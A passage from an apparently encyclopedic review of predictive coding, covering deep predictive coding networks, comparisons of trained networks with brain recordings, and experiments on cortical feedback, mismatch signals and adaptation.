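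This restores the generative side of the 1999 model without giving up classification. It also doubles the symmetry requirement, because the energy's gradient contains the transpose of each set of prediction weights. Kinman and Žilić (2026) report in *Error-Based Bidirectional Predictive Coding Enables Deep, 4-Bit Predictive Coding Networks* that the images convolutional versions generate for CIFAR-10 contain grid-like artefacts from max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. Removing max-pooling lowers accuracy by about 23 points.

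Kinman and Žilić combined bidirectional networks with ePC and tested them with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Low precision would save energy on special hardware, but it should make a fading error even harder to transmit. With six layers and eight inference steps, the standard bidirectional network's accuracy fell to chance, about 10%. The ePC version, which adjusts errors, scored more than 50 points higher after one pass through the training images, and it trained stably with up to eight layers. Going from 32 bits to 4 lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points, and by less than 2 in the best number formats.

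Solving for the errors became unstable in networks with more than three layers, even at full precision. The errors reached about 1,000 with six layers, compared with about 0.06 with two. Kinman and Žilić fixed this by capping the size of each update. They used fully connected networks and only two datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The computer also kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights and ran backpropagation during inference, so a chip with only 4-bit numbers and local connections could not yet train this way.

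### ImageNet and transformers

In June 2026, Kerjan and colleagues reported training a ten-layer convolutional predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet, the largest image set used to train a predictive coding network. It contains 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Training method | Correct first guess | Correct within five guesses | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding, centre nudging | 66.2% | 86.8% | 18 days |
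| Predictive coding, random nudging | 65.3% | 86.0% | 10 days |
| Backpropagation | 67.7% | 87.8% | 36 hours |

Kerjan and colleagues used a step size of 1, which kept the error from fading as it crossed layers. Updating all the layers at once worked poorly, so they alternated between even-numbered and odd-numbered layers, and ten rounds were enough for ten layers. The activities often settled at a higher energy than they started with. Inference therefore reached an equilibrium that was not always a minimum, unlike the descent that Rao and Ballard described.

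Centre nudging requires the network to settle twice for each image, once towards the label and once away from it, and then to compare the two states. Random nudging uses one randomly chosen direction for each image, which nearly halves the time and avoids the comparison. Both methods use the transposed weights and need something to coordinate the alternating updates.

The nudge is also very weak, which keeps the hidden activities close to their forward-pass values. As the nudge shrinks to zero, the weight changes approach those of backpropagation. The ImageNet result therefore shows that predictive coding can approximate backpropagation at this scale, though it takes about twelve times as much computing time. The experiment doesn't test whether the larger changes in activity that Song and colleagues favour would help on ImageNet.

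Salvatori and Forasassi add depth with a loop instead of stacking layers. Their circular networks join the last hidden layer of a short chain to the first, and activity goes round the loop until it settles. The error never has to cross more than four hidden layers, while each trip round the loop adds to the effective depth. A version with two layers in the loop and 1.5 million parameters reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10 and 72.4% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the 18-layer network of Qi and colleagues. Many test images needed several trips before the network classified them correctly, so the network uses the extra depth.

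Salvatori and Forasassi also built the loop from a single transformer block, the component that large language models stack many times. The model had 8.7 million parameters and trained on 48 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of two text collections, simple children's stories and Wikipedia articles. The circular network's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, was 13.0 on the stories and 110.8 on Wikipedia, compared with 13.3 and 112.6 for the same looped model trained with exact gradients.

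Ordinary inference was too slow for the transformer when the label nudged the output. Salvatori and Forasassi replaced it with a numerical solver that uses estimates of the energy's curvature, and ran it for 150 iterations on the stories and 400 on Wikipedia. They did not compare the model with an ordinary transformer trained by backpropagation, so the gap between predictive coding and backpropagation in language modelling is still unknown.

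## Comparison: trained networks and measured brain responses

A network can classify photographs well without representing them as a brain does. Researchers compare the two by showing the same images to a network and to a person or an animal, then measuring how similar the responses are. In 2026, a network that learned from local prediction errors matched two standard image classifiers on this test, but only in a version that left out the subtraction in Rao and Ballard's equations.

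### How to compare a network with a brain

No unit in a trained network corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers can't compare them one by one. One method is to use regression to find the weighted sum of a layer's unit activities that best predicts a recorded neuron's responses, then test those predictions on new images.

Another method, representational similarity analysis, compares the distances between images in a brain region with those in a network layer. The distance between two images is 1 minus the correlation between their response patterns. For example, the distances in a brain region might be 0.2 for a dog and a cat, 0.9 for the dog and a car, and 0.8 for the cat and the car, while those in a network layer are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. The dog and the cat are closest in both, but the order of the other two pairs is reversed, so the rank correlation is 0.5. Because brains differ,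 a network's score is compared with a "noise ceiling", the correlation between one person's distances and the average of the others'. If the ceiling is 0.4, a network that scores 0.3 has reached 75% of it.

A high score shows that a network distinguishes images in much the same way as the brain region, so training like the network's could produce such a representation. The score is much weaker evidence of how the brain region computes it. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network designs with scans of human inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. After training and fitting, all nine predicted the responses well.

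These scores are especially uninformative about the wiring of the 1999 model. In its linear version, the value units have the same activity whether the network uses separate error units or lateral inhibition, so both forms would get the same score. A regression that includes both r and r_td can also compute their difference, so it can predict an error-signalling neuron from a network without error units. The scores also cannot test for tied weights in general, because when U is invertible, any stable error weights lead to the same settled activities.

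Klavinskis-Whiting, Fristed and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex*, trained the same recurrent network for different tasks and compared each version with mouse V1. Here too, a version that removed noise from the current frame predicted V1 responses almost as well as one that predicted the next frame (0.222 compared with 0.242), but its internal connections resembled those of V1 much less (0.49 compared with 0.68).

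### PredNet

PredNet was for years the best-known deep network based on predictive coding. In *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016) trained it to predict the next frame of a video. Each layer has representation units, which have a memory and produce a prediction, and separate units for positive and negative errors. For each frame, a downward pass updates the representation units using their previous state, the previous errors and the layer above. An upward pass then computes new predictions and errors.

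In PredNet, the errors pass through a set of filters and become the next layer's target. If a unit's activity is 5 and its predicted activity is 4, the error is 1. The higher level in the 1999 model uses this error to improve its prediction of the 5, whereas the next layer in PredNet has to predict a filtered version of the 1. Maida and Hosseini (2020), in *Hierarchical Predictive Coding Models in a Deep-Learning Framework*, liken such a hierarchy to a Taylor series, in which each term corrects the error remaining from the earlier terms. Jiang and Rao (2024), in *Dynamic predictive coding*, object that it is unclear what model of the world's causes this design represents.

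PredNet has no inference phase and uses separate forward and backward weights, so it can run without a transpose. However, Lotter and colleagues trained it by backpropagation through the whole network, which does use transposes. PredNet predicted frames best when training reduced only the lowest layer's errors, and considerably worse when every layer's errors counted equally. In the 1999 model, by contrast, every level reduces its own errors.

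In *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties*, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018) found that their trained network reproduced several cortical effects. Its error units responded when an image appeared and again when it disappeared. They also responded less to long bars, and cutting feedback from the layer above reduced this suppression by a median of 16%. After training on pairs of images, the network responded more strongly when the second image was not the expected one. This happened in every type of unit, so a similar response in cortex would not show that a neuron is an error unit.

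Later tests were less favourable. In *PredNet and Predictive Coding* (2019), Rane, Szügyi and colleagues trained PredNet on videos of everyday actions and found that it often just copied the previous frame. The average error grew from layer to layer, although they had expected it to shrink as each layer explained part of the input. They also confirmed that training on the lowest layer's errors alone worked best. These two findings may be related, since such training does nothing to keep errors in the higher layers small.

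PredNet also predicted neurons' responses to natural movies poorly. Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues obtained these scores for mouse V1, where 1 would be a perfect prediction after allowing for noise:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| VGG-19, trained on labelled photographs | 0.296 |
| Recurrent network trained to predict the next frame | 0.242 |
| Regression directly on the movie's pixels | 0.189 |
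| The same recurrent network, untrained | 0.175 |
| PredNet | 0.113 |

The next-frame network is their own model, but PredNet also scored below the plain regression on pixels. The ranking depends partly on the stimuli. In *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*, PredNet predicted macaque V1 responses slightly better than that paper's own model for still images, but worse for movies.

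Contrastive networks, which learn by telling matching pairs of inputs from mismatched ones, did better in higher areas too. Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2020) found in *Unsupervised Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream* that these networks predicted neural responses in several areas at least as well as networks trained with labels. According to *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, contrastive networks also did better than PredNet.

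### Six variants of one network

In October 2026, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig combined contrastive learning with a predictive hierarchy in *Local learning is all you need*. They trained their network, which they call a Predictive Brain Network, on short video clips. At each level, an encoder compresses the input from the level below and a decoder predicts the next input.

Most of the variants use a contrastive objective, which rewards a prediction for being closer to the true next input than to other inputs. If training only reduced the squared difference between a prediction and an encoded input, the encoder could reach zero error by giving every image the same useless code. A contrastive objective penalises this because a prediction can't be closer to the true input than to the others when all their codes are identical.

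The six variants share most of their architecture but differ in how they learn and whether they subtract predictions:

| Variant | Training objective above the pixels | Gradients between levels | Subtracts prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | none | no |
| Backpropagation | contrastive, top level only | yes | no |
| Backpropagation with local objectives | contrastive, every level | yes | no |
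| Local gradients | contrastive, every level | no | no |
| Local gradients with subtraction | contrastive, every level | no | yes |
| "Classic" predictive coding | squared error, every level | no | yes |

Gütlin and colleagues compared these variants with human functional MRI scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, using the 515 photographs that every participant had seen. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen linked to neural activity. For each of seven visual regions, they used other photographs to fit weights for the network's layers and time steps, then ran representational similarity analysis on the 515.

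The tests also included ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, two image classifiers trained on labelled photographs. Comparing one variant with each classifier in seven brain regions gives 14 comparisons.

| Variants | Comparisons | Better than classifier | Worse | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradients | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Both backpropagation variants | 28 | 16 | 2 | 10 |
| Both subtracting variants | 28 | 2 | 21 | 5 |

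The locally trained variant did significantly better than the classifiers in half of its comparisons, against 57% for the backpropagation variants. Blocking the gradients between levels therefore made the results only slightly worse. These figures don't measure how large the differences were.

All five trained variants matched the scans better than PredNet in all seven regions. Gütlin and colleagues had trained PredNet on the same videos with almost the same number of parameters, but it did not match the scans significantly better or worse than their untrained network in any region.

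The decoders also contained information about brain responses that the encoders lacked. Adding the decoder layers to a regression improved the fit more for the locally trained variant than for the untrained network. In three brain regions, the improvement was also larger than for the variant trained with ordinary backpropagation, and it was not significantly smaller in any region. This supports a role for top-down predictions, although the networks received each photograph as a still video, so the test did not involve predicting motion. The locally trained variant also reproduced a change over time in error signals from macaque face areas.

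### The six requirements and the 1999 model

Gütlin and colleagues list six requirements for a predictive coding model. They count their locally trained variant as meeting all six and PredNet as meeting the first four. The 1999 model does well on the same list:

| Requirement | Does the 1999 model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Each level repeats the same computation | Yes |
| Part of the system generates top-down predictions | Yes |
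| Prediction errors drive learning | Yes |
| Predictions and errors have separate populations | Yes |
| Learning is local | Yes, if value and error units connect directly |
| Predictions are probabilistic | Partly |

Rao and Ballard's network only partly meets the last requirement. They derived its equations from probabilities, but the network finds a single best estimate and does not represent how uncertain that estimate is. The locally trained variant estimates its uncertainty by making several predictions, each with different units randomly switched off.

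The list includes neither subtraction nor tied weights, so networks with very different equations can satisfy it. The locally trained variant does not use subtraction, so it has no dedicated units that carry errors while it processes an image. For the comparison with macaques, Gütlin and colleagues calculated the errors from the encoder and decoder activity, so it is debatable whether this variant has a separate population for errors.

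A reviewer raised a similar problem with *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures*, which describes another predictive hierarchy without gradients between levels. In this hierarchy, the prediction error guides learning, but units do not send it to one another. Recordings of error-signalling neurons are therefore hard to relate to either network.

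"Local" also has a weaker meaning here than in the 1999 model, where each weight changes according to the activities at its two ends. Gütlin and colleagues block gradients only between levels. Within a level, training still uses backpropagation through several layers, which requires the transposed weights. They argue that the brain might manage a short chain of such calculations but not one through thousands of operations. Their result therefore shows only that a network can do without weight transport between levels.

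The contrastive objective also requires comparing a prediction with inputs from other times. Gütlin and colleagues suggest that the brain could keep those inputs in memory. The network in the reviewed paper avoids this comparison by using a fast-learning predictor and blocking the gradient through its target. But reviewers noted that its test data were fairly simple, and it is unclear whether a large local hierarchy needs contrastive learning.

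### Why subtraction might hurt

The two subtracting variants matched early visual cortex well but did much worse in higher areas. Gütlin and colleagues argue that subtraction removes whatever a lower level can predict, leaving higher levels too little information to build abstract representations. They note that highly predictable images still produce strong responses throughout the visual areas involved in recognition. Predictions might instead scale the incoming signal, as in Spratling's divisive model.

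The clearest evidence comes from comparing the locally trained variant with the version that adds only subtraction. The "classic" variant also has a different objective, lacks the other variants' memory cells, and is trained without their small random changes to the images, so its poor results can't be attributed to subtraction alone.

Even the clearer comparison doesn't directly test the 1999 equations. In Rao and Ballard's network, value units hold an estimate over time, and errors adjust it. Suppose an input stays at 4 and a value unit starts at 0, moving halfway toward the input at each step. The errors are 4, 2 and 1, while the estimate rises to 2, 3 and 3.5. The value unit keeps the information about the input even as the error fades. A higher level that had to encode each error from scratch would instead receive a fading input.

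The subtracting variants send residuals through learned encoders and have no inference phase in which value units settle. Their memory cells, where present, could accumulate the errors, but the equations do not require this. The results are therefore stronger evidence against building a deep hierarchy by encoding residuals, as PredNet does, than against using errors to correct a lasting estimate.

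### Predicting how activity will change

Jiang and Rao's dynamic predictive coding keeps the subtraction and the inference phase of the 1999 model but adds learning over time. Its higher level predicts how the lower level's activity will change, instead of predicting the activity itself:

```
I_t     = U r_t + noise
r_(t+1) = ReLU(V r_t) + noise
V       = w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2 + ...,    where w = H(r_h)
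```

The network learns several transition matrices, V₁, V₂ and so on. A small network, H, uses the higher level's activity, r_h, to set how much each matrix contributes.

Suppose three units represent three positions, V₁ moves activity one place to the right and V₂ moves it one place to the left. With a dot in the middle and w = (1, 0), the network predicts (0, 0, 1). If the dot moves left instead, the actual activity is (1, 0, 0) and the error is (1, 0, −1). The higher level then changes until w is close to (0, 1), and w can stay there while the dot keeps moving left. Gradient descent still uses the transposes of U and of the weights in H to find these changes.

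Jiang and Rao trained a two-level network on a video filmed during a walk through a forest. Its lower units developed receptive fields that change over time, like those of cells in cat V1, and some responded to only one direction of motion. Activity lasted longer in the higher level, with a decay time of 5.49 frames compared with 2.18 in the lower level. The network had no built-in slow units, so this difference came from learning to predict changes. Recordings from monkeys show a similar difference, with activity lasting longer in the prefrontal cortex than in area MT.

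With videos of moving digits, the higher level represented the direction of motion better than the lower level did, while the lower level better represented which digit was shown. A classifier could identify the direction with 73.9% accuracy from the higher level's activity and 46.5% from the lower level's. For the digit, accuracy was 20.9% from the higher level and 76.1% from the lower.

The same network reproduced the flash-lag illusion, in which a moving object seems to be ahead of an object that flashes at the same place. The network inferred a stationary sequence for the flash and a moving one for the other object, so its estimates of their positions diverged. When the moving object reversed direction, the network's estimate first continued along the old path, then shifted to the new one as prediction errors corrected the higher level. People's perception changes similarly between early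 and late responses.

These are mostly comparisons with known effects, like those in the 1999 paper, and the network worked on images no more than 18 pixels wide. The comparisons don't show how well the network would predict brain responses to photographs such as those in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

Jiang and Rao also modelled an experiment in which rats repeatedly saw a dot move along the same path. Afterwards, showing the dot only at its starting point made V1 neurons fire in the order of the full sequence. The model reproduced this after Jiang and Rao added an associative memory that linked the first image to the higher level's activity. They compare this memory to the hippocampus, a structure outside visual cortex, and note that hippocampal damage severely impairs this kind of sequence learning in mice.

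## Recordings: error signals and the effects of silencing feedback

Networks with and without error units can match brain scans equally well, so evidence for Rao and Ballard's circuit has to come from recordings of neurons. Some physiologists have switched off a higher area and measured what changed in the area below. Others have shown animals something unexpected and searched for cells that respond to the mismatch between what the animal expected and what it saw.

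In the 1999 equations, silencing feedback has opposite effects on error units and value units. In the two-pixel example with both variances set to 1, the higher level predicts 1, the value unit settles at 1.33 and the error unit at 0.33. Silencing the higher level reduces its prediction to zero, so the error unit has nothing to subtract and pulls the value unit down until both settle at 1. This triples the error unit's activity and reduces the value unit's by a quarter.

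The effect of removing feedback also depends on the size of the stimulus. In the three-patch example, removing it raises the middle error from 0.67 to 1 for the shortest bar and from 0 to 1 for the longest. Without feedback, error units should therefore respond more strongly to every bar, and the increase should be greatest for long ones.

Almost any effect of context or expectation would fit the broad theory that the cortex makes predictions, but the 1999 circuit requires cells that subtract a specific pattern.

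### Silencing a higher area

In 1998 Hupé and colleagues cooled area MT in monkeys and recorded from V3, which receives feedback from MT. According to *The role of feedback connections in shaping the responses* (2001), a later paper from the same group, cooling made V3 neurons respond much less to a stimulus in the centre of the receptive field and greatly reduced the influence of the surround. Both effects were strongest for low-salience stimuli, which barely stand out from the background. The 2001 paper extends the finding to V1 and V2, where suppression from the surround almost disappeared for low-salience stimuli but changed far less for clearer ones.

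The group got a different result when it silenced V2. In *Response modulations by static texture surround in area V1*, Hupé, James and colleagues (2001) inactivated a strip of V2 with GABA, which inhibits neurons, and recorded from 70 V1 neurons in three anaesthetised macaques. They presented a bar in each neuron's receptive field, either alone or surrounded by rings of other bars. The surrounding bars had the same effect on the neurons' responses whether or not V2 was active.

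Silencing V2 did not remove even the delayed effects of the surrounding bars. Twelve neurons responded more when these bars were at right angles to the central one, and this enhancement began about 40 milliseconds after the response itself. Rao and Ballard had taken delays of this kind as a sign of feedback. Silencing V2 did weaken the response to a single bar in about 10% of the neurons, and the weakening appeared less than 20 milliseconds after the response began. Feedback from V2 therefore arrived early and strengthened responses.

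This result is awkward for the 1999 model, in which V2 is the natural candidate for level 2. But anaesthesia might have weakened the feedback before the experimenters silenced it. Nassi, Lomber and Born (2013), in *Corticocortical Feedback Contributes to Surround Suppression in V1 of the Alert Primate*, worked with awake macaques instead. They cooled V2 and V3 together until the parts of those areas matching the V1 recording site stopped responding to visual stimuli.

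In *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization* (2014), Nassi, Gómez-Laberge and colleagues analysed 64 recordings of single neurons or small clusters from two of these animals. Their suppression index is 1 minus the ratio of the response to a very large grating to the response to a grating of the best size, so 0 means no suppression and 1 means complete suppression. Cooling lowered the average index from 0.79 to 0.71. Responses to large gratings rose from 12 to 19 spikes per second, while the peak response hardly changed. The direction of the effect agrees with the 1999 simulations, but about 90% of the suppression remained. With low-contrast gratings, the index fell only from 0.71 to 0.68, a difference that could be due to chance.

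Cooling a whole area also disturbs every other area that receives signals from it. Nurminen, Merlin and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex* by giving V2 neurons in three anaesthetised marmosets a light-sensitive protein. A laser aimed at V1 then shut down the ends of the V2 fibres there while V2 itself kept working.

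With this feedback off, the grating size that drove V1 neurons best grew from 1.27 to 1.83 degrees of visual angle. The suppression index fell from 0.21 to 0.006 for gratings that reached just beyond the receptive field, but stayed at 0.58 for the largest gratings. The increase in preferred size is probably an overestimate, because Nurminen and colleagues used whichever laser intensity changed each neuron's preferred size the most. When they fitted smooth curves to the responses, the increase was smaller, from 1.15 to 1.34 degrees.

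| What the experimenters silenced | Animals | Effect on surround suppression in V1 | Response to a small stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT, by cooling | anaesthetised monkeys | almost gone at low salience, much smaller change otherwise | weaker |
| V2, with GABA | anaesthetised macaques | none | weaker in about 10% of neurons |
| V2 and V3, by cooling | awake macaques | index from 0.79 to 0.71 | little change |
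| V2 fibres in V1, with light | anaesthetised marmosets | near surround from 0.21 to 0.006, far surround unchanged | 32% weaker |

Anaesthesia can't explain all the disagreement, since the marmosets were anaesthetised too. Nurminen and colleagues suggest the reach of the feedback fibres as an explanation. Feedback from V2 covers only the nearer part of a V1 neuron's surround, while feedback from V3 and MT covers all of it, so an experiment that silences V2 and measures only very large stimuli could miss the effect. Stimulus salience doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because cooling MT had its largest effect on stimuli that were hard to see, whereas cooling V2 and V3 had a larger effect at high contrast than at low.

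Other sources of suppression remain when feedback is off. Some suppression in V1 begins as early as the visual response and appears first in the layer that receives input from the LGN. Like suppression in the LGN, it does not depend on orientation, so V1 probably inherits it from there. Experiments in mice show that connections within V1 also contribute. Two recent models rely on these sources. *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli* reproduces several surround effects with a local V1 circuit. Di Santo, Dipoppa and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual modulation emerges by integrating feedforward and feedback processing*, combine feedforward and feedback input, but in their model of mouse V1 the upper layers inherit most of their surround suppression from another layer of V1.

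Rao and Ballard's simulated units lost most of their endstopping without feedback, partly because the network had no other strong source of it, while cortex has several. The silencing experiments support the idea that feedback contributes to surround suppression in V1, mostly in the near surround, but they rule out feedback from V2 as the main cause.

### Subtraction or a change of gain

Responses to small stimuli fit the subtraction circuit less well. Without V2 feedback, marmoset neurons responded 32% less on average to gratings that matched their receptive fields, and 29% more to gratings that extended slightly further. In the linear model, an error unit that has lost a positive prediction should respond more at both sizes, and a value unit should respond less at both. A sample containing both kinds of unit could produce these averages, but some individual neurons showed both the decrease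 and the increase.

About a third of the neurons did respond less at every size, as value units should. These neurons also had the strongest surround suppression, the property Rao and Ballard used to identify error units. Spratling's view that suppressed cells in V1 are value units fits this finding better.

Nurminen and colleagues reproduced most of their results with a network that subtracts no predictions. In this network, feedback excites both excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and the inhibitory ones start firing only when their input is strong. If feedback weakens a little, the inhibitory neurons need a larger stimulus to start firing, so the excitatory ones add up input over a wider area. If feedback weakens further, all responses shrink. Halving the feedback enlarged the preferred stimulus size by 20% and removed 70% of the near-surround suppression, compared with 44% and 95% in the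 recordings. The network didn't easily reproduce the neurons whose responses fell at every stimulus size.

Curve fitting also supports division over subtraction. Nurminen and colleagues modelled each neuron's responses with an excitatory centre and a broader inhibitory surround that either divided the response or subtracted from it. Division fitted better for 79% of neurons, and the two fitted about equally well for the rest. Nassi and colleagues assumed division, and in their fits, cooling V2 and V3 mainly narrowed the region that contributes to the divisor, from 1.96 to 1.72 degrees. Such curves describe a circuit's output rather than its wiring, and repeated subtraction can produce results that resemble division, as Rao and Ballard noted.

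A more basic difficulty is that feedback often strengthens responses. *Suppressing feedback signals to visual cortex abolishes attentional modulation* describes monkeys that performed a spatial attention task while experimenters silenced the endings of V4 fibres in V1. V1 neurons then responded with lower gain, and the population encoded the stimulus less accurately. Han and VanRullen (2016) write in *Shape perception enhances perceived contrast* that most brain-imaging studies show less activity when feedback can predict the input, yet most feedback between areas excites its targets, which are mostly excitatory neurons.

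Petro, Vizioli and Muckli (2014), in *Contributions of cortical feedback to sensory processing in primary visual cortex*, discuss a mechanism that amplifies expected input in layer 5 neurons. When feedback reaches the upper dendrites of one of these neurons at the same time as sensory input reaches its cell body, a calcium spike in the dendrite can turn one output spike into a burst of two to four. This larger response to predictable input could still be compatible with predictive coding if the neuron is a value unit, whose activity should rise toward a higher prediction, but it would be hard to reconcile with an error unit.

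Defenders of predictive coding also argue that feedback carries two kinds of signal. Shipp (2024), in *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry*, works from Friston's version of the theory, in which some feedback cells send predictions and others send precisions, which turn the gain of error units up or down. Silencing both kinds of cell together could raise some responses and lower others. The 1999 network has no second signal, because Rao and Ballard fixed its precisions by hand. The two-signal theory fits more of the data, but it is harder to refute until someone can silence the two kinds of cell separately.

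### How specific the feedback is

Subtraction works only if feedback reaches the right cells. In the 1999 model, a unit that predicts a vertical edge lowers the error for that edge but not for a horizontal one.

Fişek, Herrmann and colleagues (*Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex*, 2023) mapped the effects of feedback in mice. They used light to activate small groups of neurons in LM, a higher area often compared with V2 in monkeys, and recorded from neurons in V1. Feedback was more likely to suppress a V1 neuron when it and the LM group covered the same part of the visual field, and more likely to excite it when they covered different parts. The two effects overlapped over a wide range of distances, and each LM group detectably changed the activity of only about three V1 neurons on average.

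*Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation* describes the suppression at matching locations as consistent with predictive coding. The location fits the theory, but the suppression may be too coarse to subtract a particular edge well. Fişek and colleagues found that activating LM groups lowered the average signal in the upper dendrites of V1 neurons for every combination of groups and dendrites they sampled. They concluded that the suppression is dense and non-specific, while the excitation may be sparse.

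Work on V4 also provides evidence against specific subtraction. In *A central and unified role of corticocortical feedback in parsing visual scenes* (2025), monkeys performed several tasks that required separating a figure from its background, with V4 either active or silenced. Feedback from V4 both excited and inhibited V1, mainly late in the response, and the two effects differed in timing and spatial spread. Neither effect depended on the local features a V1 neuron preferred. The feedback clearly helps to interpret a scene, but it seems to label regions of the image instead of cancelling particular features. V4 is further up the hierarchy than V2, so feedback from V2 could still be more specific.

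Another result from mice fits the 1999 equations better. Some V1 neurons respond to a large grating with a grey hole over their receptive field, although nothing inside the field should excite them. This response is slower than an ordinary visual response, and silencing higher areas weakens it more than it weakens an ordinary response. The three-patch example shows why an error unit might do this. If a bar fills the outer patches and skips the middle one, the level-2 unit predicts 2/3 for every patch, so the middle error is −2/3. A cell that signals negative errors would fire, but only with feedback intact.

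A value unit could fire for the same stimulus, because the prediction from above raises its estimate, as if filling in the missing piece. Distinguishing value units from error units requires a stimulus that matches the prediction, which should silence the error unit but leave the value unit active. The mouse neurons are less active when a grating covers both the centre and the surround, as error units should be, but inhibition within V1 could have the same effect.

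### A running mouse and a display that stops

The most direct evidence for cells that subtract comes from mice running on a ball in front of a screen. The pattern on the screen normally moves at the mouse's running speed, as its surroundings would, but the experimenters briefly stop it while the mouse keeps running. Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener (2012), in *Sensorimotor Mismatch Signals in Primary Visual Cortex of the Behaving Mouse*, found neurons in layers 2 and 3 of V1 that responded strongly to these interruptions. Petro and colleagues report that V1 neurons also responded when the mouse ran in complete darkness, about as much as they did to gratings, so information about running reaches V1 without visual input.

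Suppose running leads the cortex to expect a visual speed of 10. If the display stops, the error is 0 − 10 = −10. If the mouse stands still and the display moves at 10, the error is +10. Most cortical neurons fire too slowly to signal the negative error by firing less, but the two populations that Rao and Ballard suggested could signal both:

```
positive-error cell:  max(0, input − prediction)
negative-error cell:  max(0, prediction − input)
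```

Visual input should excite the first kind of cell and inhibit the second, and the prediction should do the reverse. Jordan and Keller (2020) tested this in *Opposing Influence of Top-down and Bottom-up Input on Excitatory Layer 2/3 Neurons* by recording neurons' internal voltage, which can fall as well as rise. When the display stopped, the voltage rose in some layer 2/3 neurons and fell in others. Visual motion and running pushed the voltage in opposite directions, as subtraction requires. In deeper layers, the two inputs seemed to add, which is more like a value unit combining evidence.

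The two kinds of response may come from different types of cell. O'Toole, Oyibo and Keller (2023), in *Molecularly targetable cell types in mouse visual cortex have distinguishable prediction error responses*, marked layer 2/3 neurons that were active during each kind of error and measured which genes they expressed. One known genetic type was more common among cells active during negative errors, and another among cells active during positive ones. Separate populations therefore look plausible, but Mikulasch and colleagues' question about how one synapse could learn from both remains open.

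Muzzu and Saleem (2021) offered a simpler explanation in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*. They showed mice gratings that drifted at a speed unrelated to the animals' running and stopped unexpectedly. V1 neurons still responded to the stop, and more strongly when the mouse was running. The responsive neurons tended to respond best to slow visual motion. A cell that responds best to slow stimuli and becomes more excitable during running would respond to a stopped display without computing a prediction error.

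Vasilevskaya, Keller and colleagues replied in 2023 that Muzzu and Saleem had not compared these responses directly with responses to a true mismatch, and that greater excitability during running did not explain the mismatch responses in their own data. An earlier experiment from Keller's laboratory also counts against the simple explanation, because mice raised with visual motion unrelated to their running had quite different mismatch responses from mice raised with normal coupling. Visual experience can also change a cell's preferences, so this result isn't decisive, but learned predictions explain it more naturally. At least some layer 2/3 neurons therefore probably compute the difference between predicted and actual visual input.

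The result supports one component of the 1999 circuit but doesn't test others. The prediction in this experiment depends on the mouse's own movement, whereas in Rao and Ballard's model it comes from a higher visual area that has inferred the causes of the image. The recordings also don't establish that V1 sends only the errors to the next area.

### Faces in the wrong order

Several patches of macaque cortex respond mainly to faces, and they form a hierarchy. Cells in the lowest patch, ML, respond to a face from particular angles, while cells in higher patches respond to a particular person from many angles. In *High-Level Prediction Signals in a Low-Level Area*, Schwiedrzik and Freiwald (2017) tested learned predictions by training monkeys on fixed sequences of faces and then breaking the sequences while recording from ML.

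ML responded more when the wrong face appeared. The extra response depended on whose face it was but not on the viewing angle, although ML's ordinary responses are sensitive to angle. Such a signal most likely comes from a higher patch, so this is good evidence that predictions from higher areas reach a lower area.

The same detail is hard to reconcile with the 1999 equations, which compare the prediction with the lower level's activity. If ML cells distinguish angles, seeing the predicted person from an unpredicted angle should produce an error. An error signal that ignores the angle looks more like the result of a comparison made at the higher level and then passed down. The finding therefore supports hierarchical prediction more strongly than it supports Rao and Ballard's equations.

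The 1999 network predicts only present activity, so experiments with sequences test later extensions of it, such as dynamic predictive coding, more than they test the original model.

### Expectation or stimulus history

Neurons respond less to a stimulus the animal has just seen, an effect called adaptation. An expected stimulus is often one the animal has seen recently or many times, so adaptation can look like a smaller prediction error. In *Evaluating the evidence for expectation suppression in the visual system*, Feuerriegel, Vogels and Kovács (2021) reviewed studies with adaptation, attention, surprise and novelty in mind. They found evidence for a genuine effect of expectation in some experiments where animals had learned sequences for weeks, but the evidence was inconsistent when learning lasted only a session or two.

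One way to separate the two explanations is to make a repetition unexpected. Suppose an animal learns the pattern A A A B, in which three identical gratings precede a different one. It then expects the B, even though B differs from the gratings just before it. If the sequence occasionally ends in a fourth A, that A is unexpected, although the neurons have adapted to it.

| Last grating | Expected by the animal? | Adapted? | Response if neurons signal error | Response if neurons only adapt |
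|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, the usual ending | yes | no | small | large |
| A, the rare ending | no | yes | large | small |

Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Adaptation, not prediction, drives neuronal spiking responses in mammalian sensory cortex*, recording from many areas at once in mice and monkeys. The mouse recordings came from OpenScope, an Allen Institute programme that runs experiments proposed by outside researchers. In early visual areas, neurons responded strongly to the expected B, and the unexpected A produced no clear error signal. Responses to the broken rule appeared mainly in higher-order areas.

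This is the strongest evidence against the idea that early visual cortex routinely signals errors about time. The responses in higher areas make it difficult to argue that the animals hadn't learned the rule. A defender could reply that a rule spanning four stimuli belongs to a high level of the hierarchy, which would resolve the error without involving V1, and that the same animals might show errors in V1 for simpler regularities. This reply is reasonable, but it requires a theory of errors at every level to specify in advance which level should detect which violation.

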